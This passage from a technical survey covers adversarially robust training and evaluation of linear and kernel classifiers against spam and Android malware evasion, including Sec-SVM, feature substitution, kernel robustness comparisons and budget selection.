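If uⱼ and vⱼ are both positive, subtracting the same amount from both leaves the weight unchanged and can only loosen the first constraint, so the split never overstates the damage at the optimum.

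For the free-range model, dᵢⱼ = C_f(xᵢⱼ − minⱼ) and rᵢⱼ = C_f(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ). For the restrained model, a feature above its target has dᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − tⱼ) and rᵢⱼ = 0, and a feature below its target has dᵢⱼ = 0 and rᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ(tⱼ − xᵢⱼ). Zhou and colleagues reach their programs through duality, with separate copies of u and v for each example, but one shared copy is enough. (Their restrained program also sets no limit on a feature that already equals its target, which forces that feature's weight to zero. Setting dᵢⱼ and rᵢⱼ to zero avoids the problem.)

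Neither model limits the number of features that change. The duality argument behind FDROP still works for a malware author who can add up to K absent features and remove none. When features are 0 or 1, adding feature j lowers the margin by −wⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ), so this quantity replaces the feature's contribution. The sum in the first constraint becomes Kzᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ, with zᵢ + sᵢⱼ ≥ −wⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ) and zᵢ, sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

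### Results on spam and web pages

Zhou and colleagues tested the two models on Spambase and on a collection of 350,000 web pages with 254 features. They trained on about 230 emails and 3,500 pages and averaged the results over ten runs. At test time, they moved each malicious example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table shows accuracy in percent for different fractions of that distance.

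| Dataset and training method | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, ordinary support vector machine | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
| Spambase, free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 59.3 |
| Spambase, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| Spambase, restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 58.6 |
| Web pages, ordinary support vector machine | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
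| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 46.3 |
| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Web pages, restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 45.4 |

The restrained classifiers come from separate runs, in which the ordinary machine's accuracy differed by up to about 2 points. In the last column, every malicious example is a copy of a legitimate one, so no classifier can tell them apart.

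On Spambase, both models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered mail and gained about 10 points when spam moved halfway. On the web pages, the free-range model was much too pessimistic. With C_f = 0.9, its accuracy was the same under every attack, as happens when a classifier gives every page the same label.

The formula for the worst case explains this failure. In the free-range model, the adversary moves each malicious example a share C_f of the way to the point with the lowest score in the whole range, so

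worst-case score = (1 − C_f) × clean score + C_f × lowest possible score

At C_f = 1, all malicious examples end up at the same point, so a classifier can classify them correctly only by labelling every possible input malicious. When C_f is slightly below 1, so little of the clean score remains that training may do no better than it does at C_f = 1.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a C_f of at most 0.3, but on the web pages even 0.3 reduced accuracy on unaltered data by 11 points. They say the restrained model does not reduce accuracy on these pages when nobody attacks, which is true at C_ξ = 0.1 but not at the more protective settings they recommend. At C_ξ = 0.9, accuracy fell by about 5 points. The web-page tests also kept C_δ at 1, so training did not cover features that were absent from a page. The simulated attacker moved towards a random legitimate example without considering the classifier's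 weights, so the results show resistance to imitation but not to the worst permitted change.

### Bounds on each weight

A simpler approach limits the weights instead of modelling the attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied it to Drebin, an Android malware detector that runs a linear support vector machine on the phone. Each Drebin feature is 1 if a certain permission, system call, network address or other string is present in the app, and 0 otherwise. Their method, Sec-SVM, keeps the usual objective and adds a lower and an upper bound for every weight:

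lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ hⱼ

The training algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps and moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. The bounds, like the weight cap that Dekel and colleagues used, keep the score from depending on only a few features.

With two bounds, a defender can treat insertion and removal differently. The attacker gains only by inserting features with negative weights or removing features with positive ones. If all features share the lower bound l and the upper bound h, then A insertions and R removals lower an app's score by at most A|l| + Rh. With l = −0.1 and h = 0.5, bringing a score of 2 down to zero takes at least 20 insertions alone or 4 removals alone. A defender who expects mostly insertions should therefore tighten the lower bound first. Permissions that an app needs to work can keep large positive weights, since the attacker cannot remove them.

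Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. They averaged results over ten runs, each trained on 30,000 apps. The simulated attacker knew the classifier's weights, could add any feature and could remove features found in the code but not those in the app's manifest, which lists its permissions and components. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of benign apps, the ordinary support vector machine's (SVM's) detection rate dropped to 60 percent after 2 feature changes. Sec-SVM's rate fell that far only after 15 changes, 7.5 times as many, which the paper rounds to about ten. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

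The team also tested an average of 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features. The averaged classifier's weights were more even than the ordinary machine's but less even than Sec-SVM's, and its largest absolute weight was about 1. The averaged classifier detected more than 96 percent of unaltered malware, the most of any method, but was easier to evade than Sec-SVM. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

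Bounding the weights reduces detection of unaltered malware much more in some tests than in others. In the original experiments, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less of it than the ordinary machine. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, later trained both on a newer collection of about 170,000 apps, with a maximum weight of 0.25 for Sec-SVM. The ordinary machine detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90 percent, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69 percent. The researchers had chosen the bound so that the area under the ROC curve fell by no more than 2 percent, but that area averages over all thresholds, so it can fall only slightly even when detection drops sharply at the threshold in use. The two detectors may also have had different false-alarm rates at that threshold.

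An extreme choice is to set every lower bound to zero. The detector then cannot count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, so no insertion can lower the score. Incer and co-authors trained classifiers with this property, called monotonic classifiers, to detect Windows malware. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, detection fell by an average of 13 percent, false alarms were frequent, and people had to select suitable features by hand.

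### Tests with working apps

In the original Sec-SVM evaluation, the simulated attacker edited feature vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues instead altered real malicious apps, then installed and ran them on an emulator as a basic check that they still worked. For both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, they produced an undetected version of every app that the classifier had originally caught, except those on which their software failed.

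Evading Sec-SVM did require changing more features, as its designers intended. But the altered apps were similar in size and structure whichever classifier they had to evade, and altering one usually took less than two minutes. One edit to an app can change many features, so the extra feature changes required little extra work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features "overestimates" Sec-SVM's robustness. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights, so the result applies to a well-informed attacker.

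A 2025 competition repeated the comparison with newer detectors. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* announced separate tests for altered feature vectors, altered apps and changes in malware over time. The figures below for the altered-apps track come from Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an entry that classifies each app in several steps instead of with one linear score.

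| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware detected, no attack | Malware detected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.4% | 77.3% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.4% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 77.7% |

Here the weight bounds lowered detection by only about 2 points, but they also gave little protection. DeepTrust lost almost no detection under attack but produced more than twice as many false alarms. Its result comes from a single competition attack, so it is weak evidence of how DeepTrust would perform against an attack designed specifically to evade it.

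### Replacing one feature with another

A spammer who can't drop the word "money" may write "cash" instead. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik studied attackers who can make such replacements. The usual cost function, from Lowd and Meek, adds up the changes to all features, so replacing a word counts as one removal and one insertion. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable features, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a letter or two, into equivalence classes, and assign zero cost to replacements within a class.

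Feature selection can weaken a filter when spammers can replace words without penalty. Suppose a filter keeps "money" with a weight of 1 and discards "cash" as redundant. Replacing "money" with "cash" then reduces the margin by 1. If the filter had kept both words with similar weights, the replacement would have barely changed the margin.

To measure the effect, Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on the features whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. On the Enron email collection, they varied the number of features from 5 to 1,000. Without an attacker, the error stopped falling once the classifier had a certain number of features. With an attacker, the best number of features was higher, and evasion could account for most of the error when much of the mail was malicious. Larger equivalence classes made the problem worse.

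Their simpler remedy replaces each class of interchangeable features with a single feature that records whether any member is present, or how often the members occur in total. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the classifier's input unchanged. The method often did much better on Enron than two existing game-theoretic methods, but relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error. Merging features also discards evidence. The misspelling "claerance" is a much stronger sign of spam than "clearance", and a filter that treats them as the same word cannot use the difference. The defender also has to list the replacements in advance.

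The second remedy, called SMA, trains a linear classifier against attackers who each look for the smallest change that gets past it. If that change exceeds an attacker's limit, the attacker sends the original message. Unlike the adversary in the minimax problem, these attackers don't try to maximize the classifier's loss. The loss is therefore not a maximum of convex functions, and training is not a convex problem. Li and Vorobeychik write it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables select each attacker's response.

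The full program is too large to solve, so SMA groups the malicious examples into 100 clusters with one attacker each. It starts with a short list of possible attacks, solves the program, extends the list with the attackers' best responses to the new classifier, and repeats. The solution is locally optimal but not proven to be globally optimal. SMA had lower error than all the alternatives on Enron, Ling-spam and a collection of internet advertisements. It also used more features as the attackers became stronger, even though its L1 penalty favours using few. The attackers in the test followed the same model of costs and queries as those in training, which gave SMA an advantage over methods designed for other attackers.

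### When a feature budget misdescribes the attacker

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish attacks that modify the real object, such as a PDF file, from attacks that modify its feature vector directly. For a photograph whose features are its pixels, the two are nearly the same, so a limit on feature changes describes real changes fairly well. For apps and documents, a small change to the object can cause a large change in its features, or the reverse.

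A budget on the number of feature changes understates the attacker's power when one edit changes several features. If no weight exceeds 0.25 in magnitude, lowering an app's score from 3 to 0 takes at least 12 feature changes, but a single edit can do it by adding 12 features with weights of −0.25. The budget also overstates the effort of replacing a word with its synonym, because it counts the deletion and the insertion as two changes.

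A budget can also allow changes that no attacker could make. In *Rapid Degradation of Linear Android Malware Detection under White-Box Feature-Space Perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.1. The F1 score, which combines detection and false alarms, fell by 68 to 84 percent. But if a feature records whether an app requests a permission, its value can only be 0 or 1, so no real app could produce a shift of 0.1. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a real attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, and the result must keep its original function, look plausible to a person and survive routine processing before classification.

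Sometimes the number of changes has no natural limit. A malware author can keep adding unused material to an app until its feature vector closely resembles that of a benign one. Demontis and colleagues note that no learning algorithm can then separate the two, so the defender needs features that are harder to manipulate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) shows how much test results can depend on the limit. Against one detector, its attack succeeded 36 percent of the time with fewer than 10 changed features and 95 percent of the time with no limit. Two adversarially trained detectors also resisted the attack better under small limits but failed in 97 and 99 percent of cases with no limit.

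Pierazzi and colleagues suggest first studying edits to real objects, then using them to define the permitted feature changes. For a linear classifier, the defender can record which features each possible edit changes and let the adversary choose up to K edits. If no two edits affect the same feature, the defender can find the worst case by sorting the edits by how much they lower the margin, as with features for deletions. If edits overlap, the worst case is harder to find, because two edits that add the same permission lower the margin only once.

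## Extending robust training to kernel classifiers

A kernel classifier can learn that two words are suspicious only when they appear together, which no linear classifier can express. Its score,

f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

is linear in the weights w but usually not in the input x. The worst-case loss is still convex in the weights, as it is for any uncertainty set. But an adversary changes x, not Φ(x), so neither a dual norm of the weights nor sorting the features gives the worst case.

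### Why the worst input is hard to find

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²))

where the length scale σ sets how far the influence of each training example reaches. Suppose there is one feature, σ is 0.5, and the trained score is

f(x) = 2k(x, 0) − k(x, −1.5) − 1.5k(x, 2)

A positive example at 0 has a margin of 1.99, and the adversary may move it by up to 2 in either direction. A search that starts at 0 and always moves in the direction that lowers the margin goes left and stops near −1.5, where the margin is −0.98. It misses the worst input, which is at 2, where the margin is −1.50. A program can scan the whole range when there is one feature, but not when there are 784 pixels.

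A search that stops too early underestimates the worst-case loss, so training guards against a weaker adversary than the one specified. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) also identify this search as the difficulty. The training problem is convex, but the inner maximization is not concave, so it can have peaks below the true maximum, and it is generally intractable.

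Ordinary kernel training is possible in an infinite-dimensional space because the best weights are always a weighted sum of the mapped training examples. A second obstacle is that this guarantee no longer applies when the loss depends on every input in a region around each example, as Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*.

Both obstacles disappear if the adversary can choose from only a short list of changes. In the digit experiment by Teo and colleagues, a program could try all 20 transformations, such as shifts and rotations, and include each transformed image in the sum as if it were another training example.

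### Why deletion has no simple kernel form

In place of ordinary dot products between examples, FDROP's dual contains

Σⱼ xᵢⱼxₖⱼ(1 − λᵢⱼ)(1 − λₖⱼ)

for each pair of examples i and k, where λᵢⱼ is the deleted share of feature j in example i. The shares are unknowns that the solver sets feature by feature, so it needs the individual coordinates, which a kernel function does not supply. A program could compute the kernel between partly deleted examples instead, but the result would generally depend on the shares in a way that makes the problem nonconvex.

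The rule for finding the worst deletions also fails, because the damage from several deletions is no longer the sum of the damage from each. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 can represent the score 2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃, which gives the message (1, 1, 1) a margin of 3.5. Deleting the first or the second feature lowers the margin by 2, and deleting the third lowers it by 1.5. Sorting would therefore select the first two, but deleting both lowers the margin by only 2, because they share a single term. Deleting the first and third lowers it by 3.5.

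### Moving the adversary into the kernel feature space

One way to avoid these problems is to let the adversary move the mapped point Φ(x) directly, by any vector of length up to r. The classifier is linear in that space, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives the worst case:

worst-case margin = y·f(x) − r‖w‖

The length of w can be computed from kernel values alone, as the square root of Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢαₖyᵢyₖk(xᵢ, xₖ).

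Xu and colleagues show that their equivalence with norm regularization also holds for kernel classifiers if all the examples share one budget instead, provided the classes are not separable in the kernel feature space. This condition often fails because a Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training inputs. When the classes are separable, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

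A guarantee in the kernel feature space is useful only if it says something about inputs. The distance that a change δ moves the mapped point follows from the kernel:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x, x + δ)

For the Gaussian kernel, the right side is 2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). With σ = 2, an input change of length 0.9 moves the mapped point by 0.44. A ball of radius 0.44 around Φ(x) contains every point that such a change can reach, so a classifier that withstands every shift within that ball also withstands the input change.

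### The 2013 counterexample

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues made a stronger claim than this containment for kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs and decrease as it grows. They claimed that the highest score an input change can produce equals the highest score over the corresponding ball. If so, training against the ball would be exactly as demanding as training against changes to the input.

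Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu*, disproved the claim by choosing w = Φ(x) with a Gaussian kernel. The score of any input x′ is then k(x, x′), which is 1 at x and lower everywhere else, so no change to x can raise the score above 1. In the kernel feature space, however, the adversary can move Φ(x) further along w, which raises the score to 1.44 in the example above.

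Under a Gaussian kernel, all mapped inputs have length 1, so a point of length 1.44 in the kernel feature space is at least 0.44 away from every mapped input. It was therefore a mistake to assume that mapped inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in that space.

The containment still holds, and the paper's consistency proof for kernel classifiers relies only on that. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi note that Xu and colleagues did not use the false theorem anywhere else. But the counterexample shows that the feature-space adversary can be stronger than necessary. In the same example, an input change of 0.9 can lower the score only from 1 to 0.90, while the feature-space adversary can lower it to 0.56.

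### Regression with a feature-space adversary

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2025 paper uses this adversary for regression and gives each example its own budget r. As in linear regression, the worst-case squared error has a closed form:

(|y − f(x)| + r‖w‖)²

Kernel ridge regression, whose penalty λ‖w‖² is separate from the error, does not minimize this directly. The algorithm therefore uses an identity for two positive numbers a and c:

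(a + c)² = min of a²/η + c²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1

The minimum is at η = a/(a + c). Taking a as the error |y − f(x)| and c as r‖w‖ turns the loss into a weighted squared error plus a weighted squared norm. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Solve a kernel ridge regression in which each example has its own weight.
2. Set each example's weight to 1/η for the new function, and update the penalty λ in the same way.

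If r‖w‖ is 0.25, an example with an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.5 and one with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 3.5. Examples that the function already fits well therefore count for more in the next round. A small constant prevents division by zero and guarantees convergence. Each round takes O(n³) time for n examples, and a few rounds are usually enough.

As in the linear case, the user can set the budget without knowing the noise. Let s be the size of the noise in the outputs and R the norm of the true function. With r proportional to 1/√n, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the average squared error at the training inputs by a multiple of sR/√n. Kernel ridge regression has a comparable bound only if the user sets λ from the ratio s/R. Otherwise, its bound grows with s² + R². For s = 0.1 and R = 1, the two quantities are 0.1 and 1.01. On several regression benchmarks, the method with its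 default budget did as well as or better than kernel ridge regression whose penalty was tuned by cross-validation. (Both methods still had a kernel parameter to tune.)

The team also attacked the inputs of models trained on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | L-infinity attack, 0.1 |
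|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space adversary, default r | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space adversary, r = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversary, r = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversary, L2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space adversary, L-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Surprisingly, training against changes in feature space works better than training against changes to the input, even though the attacker changes the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. The results fit that explanation, because the models trained against input changes score almost the same as ordinary ridge regression, as if their training had barely worked. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about how hard the input-space problem is to solve than about which adversary is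 the better model.

The formal guarantee also covers much less than these attacks. For a Gaussian kernel, a small radius r covers input changes up to a length of about σr, so with σ = 1 and r = 0.01 the guarantee stops at 0.01. (The paper's table of covered changes appears to use r where the definition of distance requires r², for the Gaussian and two similar kernels. For σ = 1 and r = 0.1, this overstates the covered change by a factor of about three.)

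### Classifiers for larger datasets

The same adversary applies to classification, where r‖w‖ goes inside the hinge loss. However, standard kernel solvers use a matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples, which has 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 images.

*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) avoids the kernel matrix with a technique from *Scalable Kernel Methods via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Dai, Xie and colleagues). Many kernels are averages over random functions of the input, called random features. Each training step can therefore use a few randomly drawn examples and a few random features to estimate the direction in which to change the classifier. These estimates are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps.

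Wu and colleagues first relate changes in the input space to changes in the kernel feature space, and describe the resulting problem as equivalent to adversarial training. Yadav and colleagues instead describe it as a convex upper bound on the adversarial loss, and think such bounds are often too conservative. The 2013 counterexample supports the second description, at least for a Gaussian kernel and an adversary who can change only the input.

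### Penalizing the slope of the score

The other approach keeps the adversary in the input space and approximates the damage. Yadav and colleagues start from the first-order approximation of the loss near an example,

loss(f(x + δ)) ≈ loss(f(x)) + loss′(f(x)) × ∇f(x)·δ

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the score with respect to each feature. The right side is linear in δ, so its maximum over a norm ball follows from the dual norm, as for a linear classifier:

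loss(f(x)) + ε × |loss′(f(x))| × ‖∇f(x)‖∗

This expression is not convex in the classifier, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the weights. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), has a slope of at most 1, so replacing |loss′| with 1 can only increase the expression. For an L-infinity adversary, the training problem becomes

minimize over f: Σᵢ [loss(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

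where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in the kernel feature space. At a fixed example, the gradient is linear in the weights, so its norm is convex and so is the whole problem.

Yadav and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on the robust loss. It is an upper bound on the first-order approximation, but not on the true worst-case loss, because a score can fall by more than its slope at the starting point implies. In the 2013 counterexample, the classifier's score peaks at x, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero there even though the score can fall.

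For the Gaussian kernel and L2 changes, bounding the curvature of the score turns the estimate into a true upper bound. The score can never fall by more than

ε‖∇f(x)‖₂ + (√3/2)(ε/σ)²‖f‖

which is also convex in the weights. The table compares the estimates for the counterexample, with σ = 2 and an L2 budget of 0.9.

| Method | Estimated largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0 |
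| Exact worst case over inputs | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty with curvature term | 0.18 |
| Feature-space adversary | 0.44 |

The error can be large even when each pixel changes only slightly. For a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of length 0.88, close to the case in the table. A budget of 24/255 allows a length of 2.6, and at that distance the score in the example can fall by 0.58 while the gradient penalty is still zero.

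The penalty restores a finite solution because it depends only on the score and its slopes at the training examples. The best function is a sum of kernel values and kernel derivatives at those examples. This sum has n(d + 1) coefficients for n examples with d features, or about 47 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The kernel must be twice differentiable, which excludes kernels with a sharp point at zero distance.

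The algorithm uses the fact that ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is the maximum of δᵢ·∇f(xᵢ) over changes δᵢ whose entries lie between −ε and ε. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, updates f to reduce the loss and the current value of δᵢ·∇f(xᵢ), and moves each δᵢ in the direction of ∇f(xᵢ), clipping its entries to that range. If λ is above zero, the algorithm converges to the optimum of the approximate problem.

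For more than two classes, Yadav and colleagues restrict the form of the coefficients to reduce their number, from 471 million to 48 million for 60,000 images and ten classes. But the restriction makes the problem nonconvex, so the solution is no longer provably optimal. Training is also slow. On ten classes, adversarial training of kernel logistic regression took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for ordinary training and 12 to 15 minutes for adversarial training of the neural networks in the same study.

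### Certifying a trained kernel classifier

Bounds can also help verify a classifier after training. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) evaluates a simplified, "sound" version of the classifier on a whole region of inputs at once. Sound means the method never certifies an input that the adversary could manipulate into being misclassified. In its simplest form, the method represents each quantity as an interval instead of a number.

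In the one-feature example with three kernel terms, a budget of 0.3 gives intervals that add up to a margin of at least 1.61. This bound is almost exact and proves the example safe. With a budget of 2, the intervals give a lower bound of −2.50, although the true worst margin is −1.50. The bound is looser because the calculation takes the worst value of each term separately, as if the input could be near −1.5 and 2 at the same time. These bounds are therefore most informative for small changes.

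### Choosing the kernel to suit the attack

Changing the kernel is simpler than changing the training method. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) took the idea of matching the regularizer to the attack and extended it from linear to kernel classifiers. Its experiments on spam and PDF malware found that the choice of kernel was crucial, and that penalizing the two kinds of error differently and adjusting the kernel parameters improved security further.

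The distance formula suggests that the choice of kernel should depend on the attack. With the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₁/σ), an attacker with an L1 budget can move the mapped point by the same maximum distance whether the changes affect one feature or many. Kernels based on L1 distance therefore suit attackers who change a few features a lot. They suit L2 budgets badly, because an L2 budget of 1 on 784 features allows an L1 change of up to 28. The Gaussian kernel depends on L2 distance, so an L2 budget directly limits how far the mapped point can move.

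Russu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the other adjustments to decision functions that "better enclose the legitimate data". When a message is far from every training example, its Gaussian kernel values are all close to zero, so its score is close to the bias b. If a score of b is classified as legitimate, a spammer can evade detection by writing a message unlike anything in the training set. If the boundary instead encloses the legitimate messages, the spammer has to imitate them, which is harder.

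### The 2026 comparison with neural networks

Most of the methods above come with little evidence of how well kernel classifiers withstand direct attacks. Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest test. Their main datasets, each with ten classes of small images, were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They compared kernel classifiers trained with squared, hinge and logistic loss with a fully connected neural network and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They also trained both networks and kernel logistic regression adversarially. For each type of model, they attacked the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images.

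The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the permitted set if it leaves. The team ran two versions, one of them a single component of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. A third attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone, as a check for models whose gradients are misleading.

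The ordinary kernel classifiers usually lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the attacker's budget grew. The gap reached 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 points with two. The largest gains came from logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives accuracy on KMNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 40/255, or 16 percent of the brightness range. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy.

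| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Gaussian kernel | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 16.2% |
| Ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 12.5% |

The networks were trained against changes of only 16/255, far smaller than those in this test. The kernel itself can't explain the result, since the last two rows use the same type of kernel and do worse than both networks. The way the logistic classifier learns may explain it. Its first training step from zero gives every example in a class the same coefficient, so the score compares the input's total similarity to each class. If training stops before the coefficients become very unequal, the prediction depends on many training images, much as the prediction of a linear classifier with dense weights depends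 on many features.

Kernel logistic regression was also less accurate than almost all the other models on unaltered images, and its adversarially trained version was the least accurate of all on FashionMNIST. Other kernel classifiers lost less accuracy. A support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), was 0.6 points more accurate than the fully connected network on unaltered FashionMNIST images. LeNet was slightly more accurate than the kernel classifiers.

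The team also searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification in each of several hundred test images. For the median KMNIST image, ordinary kernel logistic regression withstood changes nearly twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did. Adversarial training with the gradient penalty made it even more robust, although the penalty is not a true upper bound.

The advantage was smaller on harder images, namely photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). On four of five randomly chosen two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, kernel classifiers beat the fully connected network by up to 4 points. The paper's summary also describes them as consistently more robust than the convolutional network, LeNet, on these tasks, but then reports that LeNet was comparable against L2 attacks and more robust against L-infinity attacks. On SVHN, the best model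 was a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly adjusts its kernel to the directions in which the score changes most. It was 20 points more accurate than the fixed Gaussian kernel it started from, so the fixed kernel was a weak classifier on that dataset even without an attack.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee, that they chose simpler datasets on which kernel classifiers are competitive, and that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernels. In their experiments, gradient attacks did overestimate the robustness of classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features, since SPSA reduced accuracy much further.

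### Kernel width and the earlier negative result

Wang's 2021 MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, seems to contradict these findings. According to Yadav and colleagues, it found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. They attribute the robustness of their own Gaussian classifiers to proper tuning, and found that a shorter length scale made these classifiers more robust. They also cite Han and Rubinstein's 2017 finding that carefully reducing the smoothness of a Gaussian kernel made support vector machines substantially more robust to gradient-based attacks.

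The length scale could reconcile the results, because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one. When σ is much larger than the distances between inputs, k(x, xᵢ) is approximately 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²). In a support vector machine with a bias, the values αᵢyᵢ add up to zero, so the terms in ‖x‖² cancel and the score is approximately

constant + (1/σ²) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This classifier is linear, so it is vulnerable to the combined effect of many small changes. With a narrow kernel, the nearest training examples dominate the score, and the boundary can run roughly halfway between the classes even where it has to bend sharply.

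However, narrowing the kernel weakens the formal guarantee. A feature-space radius r covers input changes of about σr, so halving σ at fixed r halves the covered change. The measured gain from narrow kernels must therefore come from a better-placed boundary or from attacks that fail to find the worst input.

Attacks can fail when kernels are very narrow. Two 784-pixel images that differ by about 0.36 per pixel are 10 apart. Their kernel value is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ with σ = 2, but about 10⁻⁸⁷ with σ = 0.5, which rounds to zero in single precision. If all the relevant kernel values round to zero, a gradient attack has no slope to follow. SPSA would also fail, since it relies on small input changes producing measurable output changes. Selecting models by their accuracy on unaltered images excludes the most extreme cases, and the adversarially trained ten-class models used σ = 2, so rounding is unlikely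 to explain their results. For narrower kernels, an attacker could search for adversarial images on a wider kernel, then try them on the narrow one.

The two studies may also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On KMNIST, the 2026 study's support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel had only 16.2 percent accuracy at 40/255, so it was hardly robust. The strongest evidence for robust kernel classifiers comes from logistic regression, and Yadav and colleagues say Wang's tests covered only support vector machines.

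## Setting the budget and testing the trained classifier

Every training method described so far needs a budget, such as K deleted features or a norm bound ε. Too small a budget leaves the classifier exposed, while too large a budget sacrifices accuracy on intact inputs or prevents learning altogether. The same procedure suits any uncertainty set:

1. Decide which attack strengths the classifier must withstand.
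2. Train a classifier for each budget on a grid that includes zero.
3. Compute the worst case afresh for each trained classifier on a validation set.
4. Choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error at the required strength, provided that its clean error (its error on unaltered inputs) is acceptable.
5. Plot worst-case error against attack strength on test examples that played no part in these choices. Start at zero, so that the plot includes the clean error, and add two comparisons: an ordinary classifier and the error of always predicting the more common class.

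### Choosing the budget

The training budget is a setting to tune, like C, and need not equal the attack strength in the test, which describes the threat. In Globerson and Roweis's digit tests, a budget K of about 25 worked best against 50 random deletions.

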